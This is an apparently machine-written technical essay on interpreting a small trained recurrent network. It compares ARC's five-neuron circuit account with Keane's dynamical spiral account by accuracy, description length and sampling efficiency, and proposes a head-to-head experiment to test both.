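The hand-built network's 99 percent accuracy measures how well that network does the task, not how well the circuit account predicts the trained network. The two networks' accuracies imply that they give the same answer on 94.3 to 96.3 percent of sequences. Predicting that the trained network is always right would match its answers on 95.3 percent, so the hand-built network can be at most one percentage point better than that prediction.

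The dynamical account has a similar problem. Keane studied the network on simplified inputs where it makes no mistakes, so all of its mistakes on ordinary sequences depend on the eight numbers that Keane set to zero. Because the account covers only these simplified inputs, it can't predict when the network will fail.

Keane also reports that almost every ablation severely reduces accuracy and that the network uses all its neurons. This is evidence that the five-neuron account is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much of the loss those five neurons would recover. The dynamical account would have to include nearly all the neurons too, unless a few directions in the hidden state carry everything that matters to the network's output.

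As a rough count, the weights take 3,456 bits at 8 bits each. ARC's rules describe the 85 input and recurrent weights that feed the five neurons, and reduce each to 0, 1 or −1. Stating those 85 values takes about 135 bits, and the other 347 weights take 2,776. The total is about 2,900 bits, 16 percent less than the full list, not counting any corrections for rounding.

Keane's account would be much longer than the network if stated in full, because a separate Φ for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions would require 23,040 numbers, 53 times as many as the network has. One can calculate them all from the weights, but then the explanation includes the weights. The description using a spiral and ten offset vectors could be much shorter, since two or three dimensions seem to suffice, but it would need an explicit rule for moving along the spiral before anyone could score it.

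### The missing estimate

ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network a major research breakthrough, and a full understanding, as judged by surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

It is hard to estimate this network's accuracy more efficiently than by sampling. With N random sequences, the average squared error of the measured accuracy is 0.953 × 0.047/N, or about 0.045/N. Ten thousand sequences give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points and require about 29 million multiplications. The analysis of two-number sequences would suggest an accuracy of 100 percent, which is only about as close as an estimate from 20 samples would typically be. The hand-built network's 99 percent would be about as close as an estimate from 33.

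An estimate for a single network can be close by chance. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Someone who always answered 95.3 percent would do perfectly on the original network and badly on the copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is a better test but takes more compute.

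Another commenter asked whether the spiral analysis could become a mechanistic estimate by deducing its correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that this was getting close, then posted the analysis of Φ, which makes the dynamics after the second number explicit but doesn't estimate the accuracy on ordinary sequences. Such an estimate is difficult because there are so many patterns. Sixteen neurons over ten steps give 160 switches, and eight more nonzero inputs can change any of them. ARC expects that a solution will have to combine features such as the leave-one-out maxima with a search over regions that exploits symmetries, and that an algorithm will have to do most of this.

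In mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) list of posts included no solution for this network. ARC's public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, concerns feedforward networks with random weights. ARC compares its results on such networks to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Wu and colleagues think estimates for trained feedforward networks will probably require information about how the networks changed during training, to identify which structure matters. Neither Keane nor the other reader used such information.

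*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the group's executive director, shows that much of this programme is uncertain. It says a network's behaviour very likely has a good explanation in principle, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network.

### A head-to-head experiment

The network takes so little compute to run that it would be easy to compare the two accounts directly. Each side would submit a program that predicts the network's ten scores, a translation from the network's hidden state to the program's variables, and rules for what happens after an intervention. Both sides would write these in the same language and under the same limit in bits, counting any weights they copy. Repeating the comparison with limits of 864 and 1,728 bits, a quarter and a half of the size of the full list of weights, would show whether either account gains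 more from extra length.

The organisers would then test both programs on the same inputs, which neither side had seen:

- **Ordinary sequences.** On 100,000 of them the network should make about 4,700 mistakes. The main score should be how many of these each program predicts, including the wrong position the network picks, together with its false alarms.
- **Sequences with two positive numbers and eight zeros.** The answer depends only on the positions of the two numbers and their ratio. Testing 100 ratios for each of the 90 arrangements would cover this case almost completely with 9,000 runs.
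- **Sequences of ten negative numbers.** ARC's rules imply that neurons 2 and 4 stay at zero and that neurons 6, 7 and 1 hold only the size of the last number. The five neurons then can't help to compare earlier numbers, so the circuit account suggests unusually low accuracy. Only one ordinary sequence in 1,024 is of this kind, so the average accuracy would hardly reveal a failure.
- **Sequences of 20 numbers.** The network has no outputs for positions 11 to 20, so there is no right answer, but both programs can still predict the ten scores.

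Both sides should also face the same interventions. The organisers would silence each of the 16 neurons and each of the 120 pairs for a whole run, then repeat the test with values from other sequences instead of zeros. The dynamical side could still compete if its bit budget covers the necessary weights, because it could then work out the new pattern of active neurons with one neuron permanently off. The circuit side would have to predict the effects of silencing the densely connected neurons, for which it has no rules yet.

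Each account also implies an intervention, and each program should have to predict the results of both. Adding 1 to neuron 2 halfway through a sequence should raise the network's running maximum by 1 until a larger number arrives. When the largest number is in position 3 and the second-largest is in position 7, subtracting f(3) − f(7) from the final state should change the answer from 7 to 3. The experimenters would have to estimate f from other pairs of positions. Otherwise, they would be replacing one recorded state with another, which would change the answer even if Keane's formula were wrong.

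Two further entries would help to interpret the result: a behaviour-only baseline, which is a program of the same length fitted to the network's inputs and outputs, and a combination of ARC's comparators with a reduced model of the spiral. The combination seems the most promising, since the decoded neurons explain how the network compares numbers but soon lose the numbers' positions, which the spiral model could supply.

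The organisers should repeat the contest on the five other networks of the same design that ARC provides, trained from different seeds. ARC has not analysed the version in its standard collection, and says only that it is probably fairly similar to the original. Because these networks may differ internally, as Huang and Rajan's did, each side should first apply its explanation to them by refitting only the constants. If only the circuit plan or only the spiral transfers, that would show which one describes what the task tends to produce and which describes the result of one training run.
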